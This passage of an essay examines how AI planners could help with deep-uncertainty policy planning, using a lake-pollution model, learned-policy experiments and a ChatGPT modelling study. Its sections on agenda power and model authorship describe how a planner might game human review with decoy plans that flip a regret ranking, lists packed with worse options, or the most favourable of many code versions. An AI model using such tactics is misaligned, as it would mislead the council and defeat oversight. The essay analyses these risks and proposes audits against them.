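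For the lake problem, Eker and Kwakkel generated many futures, kept those in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range, and picked a few that differed as much as possible. Searching in each of these futures gave them more robust plans and a wider variety of trade-offs than searching in the reference future alone. A planner could reasonably pick its own futures for the search, since they affect only which plans it finds, and the reviewers' ranges still determine how those plans are tested.

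This search, like the one in RAND's original method, uses only levers that people defined. *Many-objective de Novo water supply portfolio planning under deep uncertainty* addresses this limit by repeating the search on the Texas case under several formulations. Each formulation gives the city more complex decisions to make, but people still have to supply it.

### Two earlier experiments with learned policies

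Before language models were widely used to draft policy, two research teams trained neural networks to find settings for economic policies. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which four or ten AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Each run lasted ten tax years. At the start of each year, an AI planner set the tax rate for every income bracket, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learned to increase their own welfare after tax, while the planner learned to increase the welfare of the whole society. Training both together is unstable because each side keeps changing the other's problem, so the agents practised under random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

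They first tested the planner in a much simpler economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had already worked out the best tax, and it found nearly the same rates. In the larger economy with four agents, the planner's taxes beat the Saez formula by more than 8 percent on average welfare weighted toward low-income agents, and by more than 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were smaller, at over 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

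In one setting, the winning schedule had an odd shape, with its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates in the brackets on either side. Some agents learned to bunch their income into certain years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets, but the planner's taxes still outperformed the alternatives. Zheng and colleagues could not explain the schedules intuitively, so a council that received one would have had to rely on the simulated results.

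The researchers fixed the tax brackets and required one schedule for everybody. Seven brackets with rates in steps of five percentage points allow about 1.8 billion schedules, but none includes a wealth tax or school funding.

The choice of metric also changed which of the existing taxes looked better. The Saez tax always beat a simplified American federal income tax on the weighted average of welfare, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking depends on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. The agents could move income between years, for example, but could not emigrate. Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for use as real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also does not endorse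 its learned policies for policymaking.

In the other experiment, people voted on the result. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them.

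The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then trained another network to find a rule that would win the imitators' votes. New human players tried the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player's payout in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
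| Payout in proportion to the fraction of a player's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule learned from simulated players who only maximise their own return | 57.2% |
| People who had practised dividing the fund, paid £2 per vote | 62.4% |

The learned rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It combined ideas usually associated with opposing political camps. The rival rule, trained on selfish simulated players, did worse when players started with unequal amounts. It paid mainly the three poorer players, so the richest player stopped contributing and the whole group lost money.

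The researchers still had to choose a metric, even though people voted. In pilot games they had noticed that people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to their starting coins, so they programmed the imitators to vote on that basis. The network therefore optimised a formula the researchers had written, which they then tested with real votes. A council could do something similar by letting residents vote on plans an AI planner had optimised for the council's metrics.

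Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government" and would leave implementing policy to elected representatives. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews both lines of work and similar research on auctions.

### Inventing new levers

A language model can suggest a lever that nobody has defined, which neither of those networks could do. To judge whether it should, people need to compare its suggestions with their own. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for this comparison and applies it to two benchmark cases. It makes sense to assess the inputs to a decision separately from the final answer, because a model could be a good source of levers and a poor source of metrics.

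Some evidence supports that split. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, took six published decision analyses and asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to write objectives for the same situations. They then graded each set from 1 to 7 on nine properties. Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, and the sets had a median grade of 6.25 for being understandable, but only 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. The model usually wrote 20 objectives, many of which overlapped. In one of the six situations, the evacuation of large buildings, its objectives left out the risk to rescuers.

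Keeney, who wrote the expert list for the evacuation problem, thought the model's lists were better than most individuals could produce but unfit for a good decision analysis. More detailed instructions barely helped. Simon and Siebert say their main findings held for other models available at the time, although newer ones may well do better.

A list of levers can tolerate faults that would ruin a list of metrics. If a planner proposes the same treatment plant twice, the town wastes some computer time. If it writes the same metric twice, income may count double in every comparison. A missing lever costs the town one option, whereas a missing metric distorts the assessment of every plan. For this reason, a source that produces many decent ideas and some useless ones is better suited to levers. (A new lever may also have side effects that no metric covers.)

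The timing of a model's help also matters. In *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, those who had help from a language model came up with more alternatives, but the alternatives showed less strategic focus if students had that help while defining the problem. This did not happen when they used the model only to generate and evaluate ideas. The researchers suggest that early help leads people to settle on one view of the problem, which limits what they look for later. This supports having reviewers describe the problem before the planner offers any levers, as the proposed procedure does.

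People may already have thought of useful levers that are missing from the official list. In *LAMDA*, researchers used language models to turn disease-control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic into diagrams of the decisions, uncertainties and values involved. A council could try this with the minutes of its public meetings to find levers from residents and consider them alongside the AI planner's. The diagrams still need human review.

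### How an unchosen plan can change the result

Adding a useless option can do harm in some cases. Suppose the planner adds plan C to the earlier plans A and B, and C scores 2 in future 1 and 12 in future 2.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Plan B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Plan C | 2 | 12 | – | 8 |

Without C, the town chooses A, which has the smallest maximum regret. Adding C raises the best score in future 2 from 7 to 12, so regret there rises to 8 for A and 5 for B. C has a regret of 8 in future 1. B now has the smallest maximum regret, so the town switches from A to B, even though it does not adopt C and the scores of A and B have not changed.

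A planner could make B win without designing C very carefully. If C scores 2 in future 1, B wins as long as C scores between 8 and 15 in future 2. Below 8, A still wins, and above 15, C wins. The planner needs no access to the metrics or the ranges, and unlike exploiting a loophole in the scoring code, this works even when the score is completely accurate.

A fixed pass mark avoids the problem. If the council requires a score of at least 5 in each future, B passes and A fails, whether or not C is on the list. Rules based on a plan's average or worst score also depend only on that plan's own scores, so adding C could not reverse the order of A and B, though C might win. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

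C may be a real plan rather than a trick. If so, it shows that the town could get 12 in future 2 and that A would fall far short of that. A then won the original comparison only because nobody had thought of C. Eker and Kwakkel reduce the influence of the list of plans by measuring regret against the best result that an optimal policy could achieve in each future. If that benchmark is 10 in future 1 and 12 in future 2, A's largest regret is 8 and B's is 5, even before anyone submits C. But somebody still has to decide which levers the optimal policy may use.

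Suppose plan C is a large treatment plant that the town can afford only with a national grant. If the grant exists, B is the better choice under the regret rule. If it doesn't, C's score of 12 shouldn't count, and the town should stay with A. The council therefore has to check whether C is available even though it doesn't intend to choose C.

### Power over the agenda

In the late 1970s, the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied a simpler form of this power, in which an official proposes a budget, such as one for schools, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. Voters will accept a budget well above the one they want as long as they prefer it to the fallback, so a bad fallback lets an official who wants to spend more get a larger budget approved.

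The same reasoning applies to the lake. Suppose the council would ideally release 0.02 a year and dislikes a release that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If rejecting the plan means releasing 0.01, the council will accept a release just under 0.03. If rejecting it means releasing nothing, the council will accept a release just under 0.04, almost twice what it wants. The council has the final say in both cases, but the planner's power grows as the fallback gets worse for the council.

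The proposed procedure lets reviewers reject every plan, but that gives them little protection if the lake is getting dirtier in the meantime. Offering several plans may not help either, because a planner can surround the one it favours with worse ones. Even without a hidden motive, a planner whose training has given it a preference for fashionable options may fill the whole list with them, leaving the council to choose the best of a narrow selection.

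The result of even an honest vote depends on which options voters are given. The learned rule in the investment game did much better against equal shares than against its strongest traditional rival. When the starting coins were most unequal, it won only 47.4 percent of the votes against that rival, and Koster and colleagues found no reliable preference for either rule. Reporting only the first result would make the rule look much more popular than it was.

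### What people should keep

Giving the levers to a planner therefore works only if people keep three powers over them. One is setting limits on what a plan may do. The council might forbid evictions, or any plan that takes drinking water from a neighbouring town. Such limits decide questions of fairness as well as safety. One limit in the AI Economist was that everyone had to face the same tax schedule, and Zheng and colleagues expected that using richer data to tax people individually would need robust debate. The council should write its limits before the search begins, because a planner that searches hard is likely to find the most profitable plan just inside them.

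People should also judge whether a lever is available. A model can calculate how a treatment plant would affect the lake without information on whether the town owns suitable land or can hire people to run the plant. The council's engineers and lawyers can answer those questions. If the robustness rule uses regret, they need to answer them before the plans are ranked, because a plan the town can't carry out can change the result even if it doesn't win.

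To direct their attention, the computer can remove each losing plan in turn and recalculate the winner. In the example, removing C brings back A, so the council knows that its decision depends on whether C is real. This check would miss two near-identical copies of C, because removing one leaves the other in place. The computer should therefore also rank the plans using only those that the engineers have confirmed.

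The last power is the right to add options. If the planner offers only releases close to 0.04, a council member who can submit 0.02 removes most of the advantage that Romer and Rosenthal described. The freeze allows this because it leaves the levers open. Residents' plans and the option of carrying on as before should go through the same simulation as the planner's proposals. A resident's plan to plant reeds would need new code first, and its simulated results would depend on how that code models the reeds.

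## Who writes and approves the model

In the proposed division, people control the metrics and uncertainty ranges and AI planners draft the levers, but nobody is responsible for the relationships (R), the code that calculates what each plan would do. The council needs that code to test the reeds or any other plan. Whoever writes it can change which plans pass without editing a metric or a range.

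### How the code affects which plans pass

Suppose the council counts a year as clean if the lake's phosphorus stays below 0.54, and tests plans with a removal rate of 0.42 and a steady natural inflow of 0.02. A planner proposes releasing 0.04 a year. Under the standard lake equation, the plan fails in year 23, as in the earlier example.

If the code's author leaves out the recycling of phosphorus from the lake bed, phosphorus in the model levels off where removal equals total inflow, at 0.06 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.14. Every simulated year is then clean, so the plan passes.

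| | Code with recycling | Code without recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Result of releasing 0.04 a year | Passes 0.54 in year 23 | Levels off at 0.14 |
| Largest steady release that keeps the lake clean | 0.026 | 0.207 |

The omission also makes the council's range for the recycling exponent *q* useless, because *q* appears only in the recycling term. Without that term, changing *q* has no effect on the result.

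An honest author could make this mistake. At a phosphorus level of 0.05, the lake removes 0.021 a year and recycles only about 0.0025. Records from a clean lake would therefore show little recycling, and the simpler code would fit them almost as well.

A smaller change would be harder to spot. The standard equation in effect multiplies the recycling fraction by 1, and this multiplier limits how much phosphorus the lake bed can return in a year. If the code multiplies the fraction by 0.9 instead, the lake still has a tipping point and behaves much as before, but the largest safe release rises by more than a fifth, from 0.026 to about 0.032. The council is unlikely to have set a range for the multiplier, because the equation is usually written without it.

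RAND's method offers some protection, since each "future" includes a choice of relationships as well as a set of numbers. The council could run every plan with and without recycling. But somebody has to think of the alternative versions, and the proposed division only requires reviewers to set ranges for quantities.

### Whether modelling choices involve values

How a lake recycles phosphorus is a scientific question, which suggests that lake scientists should write the code and keep the town's values out of it. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether scientists can keep values out of their work. The best-known argument that they can't is the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the version that philosophers usually discuss. *How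 Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* (Henschen) sets it out in numbered steps, roughly as follows.

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that its probability is high enough.
3. How high is high enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

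Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. People should demand much stronger evidence for the safety of the drug than for the quality of the buckles, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever put the question that way.

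The same reasoning applies to the decision to leave recycling out of the lake code. Suppose that leaving it out wrongly would cost the town 50 units, because the lake would tip, while including it wrongly would cost 5 units in lost income. Let *p* be the probability that recycling is negligible. Leaving it out has an expected cost of 50(1 − *p*), and including it has an expected cost of 5*p*, so leaving it out is better only if

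$$p>\frac{50}{50+5}\approx 0.91$$

If the town considered both mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. Two modellers who both put the probability at 0.8 could therefore write different code from the same evidence if they weighed the mistakes differently.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but denies that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child or a vet might give to a pet monkey. The doctor needs to be surer than the vet that the batch contains no active virus, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe can't serve both. Always using the doctor's standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey would have the scientist give both of them the same probability and let each decide.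 The lake modeller could likewise tell the council that recycling has an 80 percent chance of being negligible, and the council could decide whether that was enough.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 80 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey answers that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. He concedes, though, that Rudner's objection is weighty, that his own view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and that these difficulties may be fatal to it.

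Deep uncertainty makes Jeffrey's solution harder to apply. He notes that the most influential statisticians of his time thought that in many cases nobody could justify any numerical probability. Long-term planning problems are often like this, so the modeller may not be able to defend a figure such as 80 percent.

Another difficulty is that scientists make many choices before they have any result to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas gives the example of experiments that test whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some unexposed animals also get cancer, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the two groups counts as a real effect. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harms. Researchers can reduce both errors only by improving the experiment, such as by using more animals. Douglas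 argues that similar risks arise when researchers classify their data and choose background assumptions. Public officials often don't learn about these choices, so they can't apply their own values to them.

In Douglas's account, values bear on how much risk of each mistake to take, and the evidence determines how likely each mistake is. She doesn't treat values as evidence, so a town's wish for a resilient lake is no reason to believe that the lake is resilient.

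Philosophers still disagree about how far this argument applies. According to *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal when their methods add little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand what they report. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) respond to a critic who rejects the argument, at least for risk assessment. They grant that his objections work against some versions of it, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can settle, and that researchers should make those choices openly.

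In the lake example, the argument gives the council a claim to decide which mistake to risk while nobody is sure whether recycling happens, but no authority over whether it does. An author who leaves recycling out of the model without saying so makes that decision for the town. The author could instead report how each plan performs with and without recycling, which would respect Jeffrey's point without requiring a probability. But authors can only report choices they know they have made, and a large model may contain thousands of choices.

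### Carbon removal in climate models

Modelling choices have had large consequences in climate policy. *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) examines integrated assessment models, which simulate the world's energy, farming and land emissions to the end of the century. These models typically calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Many assume that the market, or an imaginary planner, allocates resources perfectly and knows the future.

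The paths the models produce overwhelmingly depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale to keep warming below 2°C. Much of the removal comes from planting forests and from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide. Workman and colleagues argue that the reliance on BECCS reflects the models' assumptions and structure as much as the technology's merits. The paths require immature technologies to spread at unprecedented speed, and the models don't account for winning political and public support for those technologies.

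A model that searches for the lowest cost can favour removing emissions later over avoiding them now. As a simplified example, suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $100 today and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, the later removal costs only about $42 in today's money, so the model selects it. At 1 percent, it costs about $182, so the model selects avoiding the emissions now. If the code also assumes that the removal technology will work, the calculated cost leaves out the risk that it won't. The people who set the temperature target may never have discussed the discount rate or the assumption about the technology.

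Workman and colleagues are most concerned that these results influenced how people framed international emissions targets, and that large-scale removal became part of long-term climate plans without the public debate they think it needed. They describe the modellers as a closed community with little contact with the public or policy makers during its work, and say that modellers rarely disclose the judgements they make when setting parameters. If anyone analyses the uncertainty, it is often policy makers, after the modelling is finished.

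Such models can be made less restrictive by having them produce several very different paths that cost little more than the cheapest. Workman and colleagues mention a 2017 study that did this for energy systems. They consider it useful but still too narrow, because the cost estimates are uncertain and cost isn't the only thing that makes a path desirable.

Workman and colleagues accept that the world will need some carbon removal, partly because industries such as aviation, steel and cement will still produce emissions in 2050. They propose robust decision making as a better way to decide how much removal, but they only outline the process and don't carry it out, so the article is stronger on the problem than on the solution.

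No AI planner was involved, and nothing in the account suggests the modellers were trying to promote BECCS. The lakeside council could commit the town to a risky technology in the same way if it froze its target and ranges but accepted a least-cost model without examining it.

### ChatGPT as the author

An AI system could write the model much faster than a research community. Pei and colleagues tested this most directly by having ChatGPT 5.2 Instant draft every element of two planning problems and then write the code.

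The other problem, besides the lake, concerned a company that wants to know how much a wind-power producer could earn in an electricity market. Five producers (three conventional, one solar and one wind) each offer a quantity of electricity and a minimum price for every hour of the next day. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until demand is met. The wind producer pays a penalty if it delivers less than it promised.

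The researchers gave ChatGPT a full description of the lake. For the electricity market, they used both a full description and a brief one that left out details such as the penalty and how demand varies. They ran each of the three cases four times, for 12 runs.

Each run had four steps. ChatGPT listed the components of the problem, such as its decisions, objectives and deep uncertainties. It then described the problem from the perspectives of two interested parties, combined the perspectives into one model, and wrote the model as a Python program. The researchers checked the first three steps against a checklist and tested the program. Whenever they found a fault, they told ChatGPT to correct it. The table shows the average number of corrections per run.

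| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the components | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Adding perspectives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combining the perspectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Most of the problems caused by the brief description occurred at the start. Pei and colleagues counted the components ChatGPT identified correctly before they made any corrections, and averaged the counts over the four runs.

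| Component of the electricity market | In the researchers' own version | Found from the full description | Found from the brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (quantity and price offered) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Market rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Randomly varying quantities | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Constants | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Deep uncertainties | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Objective | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solar producer's quantity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
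| Total | 29 | 28 | 8 |

ChatGPT missed the 21 components partly because the brief description left out much of the information. The result is still a warning for a council because, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely begin with a complete description. *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in statistics, most tests of language models specify what to analyse, while real users often arrive with informal goals and leave the language model to decide.

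For the lake, ChatGPT initially found everything except the tipping point, which it identified correctly in only one of four runs. In the run the researchers describe in detail, it treated the tipping point as a constant, although the tipping point depends on the removal rate and the recycling exponent.

In the same run, ChatGPT also inferred the objective of maximising the expected discounted benefit while keeping the lake from tipping. This improved on the researchers' own list of components, which had only an economic objective. ChatGPT then suggested several robustness metrics. A council that asks an AI system only for a model may therefore also receive drafts of its metrics and robustness rule, and could approve them without noticing.

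When ChatGPT described the lake from an environmental regulator's perspective, it proposed three levers: an emissions cap, a pollution tax and phosphorus removal. The researchers had named the two perspectives in advance so they could compare the runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have identified the right interested parties by itself.

The lake program in that run had three coding errors. It looked for one of the uncertain quantities in the list of constants, got the wrong tipping point because it searched between poorly chosen limits, and generated the natural inflows incorrectly. In the detailed market runs, the program failed to accept in full some offers priced at the market price. ChatGPT fixed all these errors when the researchers pointed them out.

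After the corrections, the lake programs from all four runs matched a standard public version, apart from differences due to the random inflows. This is good evidence that ChatGPT can write a working model under close supervision. However, the lake is a famous example, so the standard code may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers included the electricity market partly for this reason, since earlier studies had modelled it in different ways.

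A conference version, *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025), reports similar results for ChatGPT-5 on the same two problems and slightly worse results for other common language models. Newer systems may well make fewer coding errors.

The experiment's main limitation is how the researchers defined success, and better coding wouldn't remove it. They counted a response as correct if it included everything in their own description, added nothing that conflicted with it and contained no coding errors. In one run with the brief market description, ChatGPT treated long-term changes in some of the constants as deep uncertainties. The researchers had held those quantities constant in their description, so they counted this as a fault and had ChatGPT change it.

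But the constants in that description include average demand and average wind output, and a company considering an investment in wind power might want to know what happens if either changes. An idea that improves the model can therefore count as an error under this definition. The definition makes sense for testing whether ChatGPT can formalise a problem that researchers already understand, but not for testing whether it would build a good model of a problem they don't. The experiment also had no comparison group of human modellers, so it doesn't show how much time ChatGPT saves or whether people would have missed the same things.

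Success on one kind of problem may not carry over to another. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* tested five language models that translated questions into formal logic for a separate program to solve. The effect of this translation on accuracy ranged from a gain of 34.8 percent on logical tasks to a loss of 44.5 percent on factual ones. A planning model depends on both logic and facts about the world.

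### Three possible authors

The council could have people write the model, have the planner write it and people audit it, or have a separate AI system write it. No published experiment appears to compare these arrangements, so the case for each rests on reasoning and related evidence.

If lake scientists write the code, the planner has no control over its own test, and the council can question them in person. The work is slow, though. Pei and colleagues say that turning stakeholders' descriptions into a model takes a lot of manual effort. Even when people write the model, the council may not hear about important assumptions, as the carbon-removal case shows. A scientist who works for the farmers may also have a stake in the result.

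The planner could write the code quickly, and the code would cover whatever levers it wanted to propose. But this breaks the rule against setting one's own test, and even an honest planner that overlooks recycling will leave it out of both the plan and the model. A planner that receives rewards for successful plans has a further opportunity. Suppose there are 20 defensible versions of the code, each of which has a 10 percent chance of passing a bad plan. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one version passes the plan is

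$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The planner can submit that version, and people who audit it may find nothing that is clearly wrong.

A separate AI system could work almost as fast without having a stake in the outcome. It would need the same safeguards as an AI system that sets the uncertainty ranges, including no access to the plans while it writes the basic model. Even then, if it starts from the same incomplete description as the planner, both may leave out the same process.

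The separate system therefore seems a better author than the planner, and having a lake scientist independently write a second version would be better still. The council could run the leading plans through both. If a plan passes in one version but fails in the other, the two authors can trace the difference to an assumption and explain it to the council. Agreement between the versions is less informative, since the four lake programs in Pei and colleagues' experiment agreed partly because the researchers had corrected them all to match the same description.

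### What an audit can catch

Someone other than the model's writer should check it. Pei and colleagues used three kinds of test. Unit tests check individual calculations, property-based tests check whether the program behaves as the description requires, and scenario tests compare its results with expected ones. Different faults in the lake code would need different checks.

| Fault | Check that could reveal it |
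|---|---|
| The program generates the wrong natural inflows | A unit test of the inflows |
| The author leaves out recycling | A test of whether a badly polluted lake stays polluted |
| The code multiplies recycling by 0.9 instead of 1 | A comparison with a trusted program or a long record of measurements |
| Both the description and the code leave out heavier rain | A review by someone who did not write the description |
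| The planner submits the most favourable of 20 versions | A record of every version it tried |

Faults that produce absurd results are the easiest to find. A common mistake with lognormal inflows is to enter their mean, 0.02, where the software expects the mean of their logarithms. The inflows are then around 1.02, about 50 times too large, and the lake tips in the first year.

Pei and colleagues' property-based test would also catch the missing recycling, because it checks whether a lake that has tipped stays polluted unless a regulator intervenes. They could write this test because they already knew that such lakes don't recover. For a less familiar system, an auditor might not know which property to test.

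Changing the recycling multiplier from 1 to 0.9 would pass that test, since the polluted lake still wouldn't recover. A comparison with the standard program would reveal the change, but a real town has no standard program for its own lake. Many years of measurements might reveal it too. One year wouldn't be enough, because at a phosphorus level of 0.14 the change reduces recycling by only about 0.002 a year, which is about as much as Pei and colleagues assumed natural inflow normally varies from year to year.

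Tests against a description can't reveal what the description leaves out. People who didn't help write it have a better chance of noticing omissions. Residents, for example, may remember floods that a programmer doesn't know about. Workman and colleagues expect this kind of participation to expose hidden values and improve people's understanding of a model's assumptions. They recommend independent checks for modelling errors, which they don't expect participation to find. A council would need both, because residents are unlikely to find faulty code.

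Auditors also can't determine which of two defensible versions is right, but they can find the choices that matter. They can have a computer raise and lower every constant in the code by 10 percent and list the changes that alter which plans pass. For example, if the planner proposes releasing 0.03 a year and the code multiplies recycling by 0.9, the plan passes, but it fails when the computer raises 0.9 to 0.99. A missing process has no constant to vary, so the auditors should also test whole processes by removing those in the code and adding those that other experts suggest.

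The council can then spend its time on the few choices that affect its decision, even if none of its members can read code. It should have final approval over those choices, and the lake scientists should advise it on which versions the evidence allows. If the scientists can't tell whether the recycling multiplier is closer to 0.9 or 1, the council should add it to the list of uncertainties and give it a range.

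## How a new lever changes metrics, uncertainties and model

The proposed division tells the council to freeze its list of uncertainties, but an audit may lead the council to add one, and a new plan can force the same change. The main objection to dividing the work by element is that it assumes reviewers can complete the metrics and the uncertainty ranges before they know the levers. This is reasonable if every plan is a schedule of pollution releases, but not if a planner invents a new kind of action, which may have effects that the council had no reason to measure.

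Freezing the metrics without weighting them, which answered Lindblom's objection, doesn't help here, because the lists themselves are incomplete.

### A chemical that binds phosphorus

The dosing plan in this example and its numbers are invented for illustration. The council has frozen two metrics, discounted benefit and the number of years out of 100 in which phosphorus stays below 0.54. To keep the arithmetic simple, the removal rate is 0.42, the natural inflow is a steady 0.02 and the lake starts with no phosphorus. If releases are the only lever, the town can safely release about 0.026 a year.

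A planner proposes dosing the lake with an aluminium salt, which binds phosphorus in the lake bed so that less of it returns to the water. Somebody adds a line to the code that halves the recycling term, and the planner combines the dose with a release of 0.08 a year. Phosphorus then levels off where removal minus recycling equals the total inflow:

$$0.42P-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P^2}{1+P^2}=0.08+0.02$$

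The solution is about 0.41, so all 100 years are clean. The town's benefit is proportional to its release, so the town earns about three times as much as it could without the chemical. The plan looks excellent when judged on the frozen elements.

The frozen elements leave out most of what could go wrong with it.

| Element | Frozen version | What the dosing plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Removal rate, recycling exponent, natural inflow | How long the binding lasts, and what a dose costs |
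| Metrics (M) | Discounted benefit, clean years | Harm to wildlife |
| Relationships (R) | Phosphorus in the water | How the binding weakens over time |

In the new line of code, the binding is permanent. Suppose it actually lasts only 11 years. By then phosphorus has reached 0.35. It passes 0.54 in year 14, and the town gets 13 clean years instead of 100.

Eleven years is a realistic figure. *Longevity and effectiveness of aluminum addition to reduce sediment phosphorus release*, a study by Brian Huser and colleagues, examined aluminium treatment in 114 lakes. The improvement lasted 11 years on average, but the range was 0 to 45 years, which is too wide for a single number in the code to represent.

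The cost of a dose is uncertain too. In *controlling phosphorus pollution*, an article from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU), Huser says researchers have trouble estimating the cost per kilogram of phosphorus removed for many treatments of this kind. The council's benefit formula adds up income from releases but doesn't subtract the cost of doses. Ignoring discounting, the town can afford to pay more than 20 years' worth of its old income for a dose that lasts 11 years, but at most about four years' worth for one that lasts two. The council therefore can't judge the cost without a range for how long a dose lasts.

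That range is hard to set because the duration depends partly on the plan. Huser explains in Stockholm University's *Modelling key to optimising outcome of aluminium treatment* that when more phosphorus flows into a lake, it settles on the bottom sooner and the lake bed starts releasing phosphorus again. A town that tripled its pollution because it had dosed the lake would probably shorten the life of the dose. The duration is therefore not a purely exogenous uncertainty, and the council needs both a range for it and an equation that links it to the town's pollution.

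The council has no metric or equation for wildlife. *Phosphorus binding compounds*, guidance from the Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council, an American group led by state regulators, notes that regulators have quantified potential risks to aquatic life, and recommends buffered forms of aluminium for water with low alkalinity. The lake model includes neither alkalinity nor fish, so it would score a careless dose the same as a careful one.

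Other binders have different side effects. *The efficacy of Phoslock® in reducing internal phosphate loading* tested a commercial product on sediment from a reservoir in North Carolina. The product reduced the release of phosphorus when the bottom water had no oxygen, but gave no extra benefit when oxygen was present. It also released ammonium, about as much as the sediment normally releases in five and a half days. This effect is small, but the researchers warn that it could add to nitrogen pollution downstream. A model that tracks only phosphorus would miss the ammonium, however much was released.

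A new lever can make a previously working metric unusable. With a removal rate of 0.42 and half the recycling, this lake has no tipping point. If the council had defined a clean year as one in which the lake stays "below its tipping point", without giving a number, the metric would have become undefined once the dose was added.

### Why RAND expected revision

Lempert and colleagues, who developed the framework, expected some uncertainties to depend on the levers. Their XLRM table for a study of sustainable development lists the cost and effectiveness of policy interventions among the uncertainties (X). Analysts can't set a sensible range for the cost of an intervention until they know what the intervention is, so they have to specify the lever (L) before they can complete at least that entry.

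They draw the same connection when they describe the ideal ensemble. It would hold every plausible future in which at least one candidate plan might fail, judged by some set of values. If *L* is the list of plans, the ideal set of futures is

$$E(L)=\bigcup_{j\in L}\{f:\text{plan } j \text{ fails in future } f\}$$

The definition depends on the list of plans, so adding a plan *k* adds every future in which *k* fails that isn't already included. A future in which the binding lasts 11 years does not belong in the lake ensemble until somebody proposes the dose, and the old code cannot represent it. The definition also depends on the metrics (M), since a plan that kills fish counts as a failure only to people who care about fish.

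Lempert and colleagues want the plans to shape the model as well. They start from the policy question and add detail to the code when the search for a robust plan requires it, because nobody can know beforehand which factors will be relevant.

### The sustainability study

Their own study shows how much can change along the way. They asked which near-term policies would bring strong economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. Their model, adapted from the earlier Wonderland model, divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South. It tracks output, population, pollution and an abstract "carrying capacity" that shrinks once pollution passes a threshold. Policymakers in the model act before they know where the threshold is, and their successors choose new policies when the damage becomes visible.

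The researchers scored each future on four measures, each an average yearly rate of improvement. Two measures combined longevity and output per person, one for the North alone and one for the world. The other two also included the environment. The actual twentieth century would score 2.1 percent on the world measure that excludes the environment.

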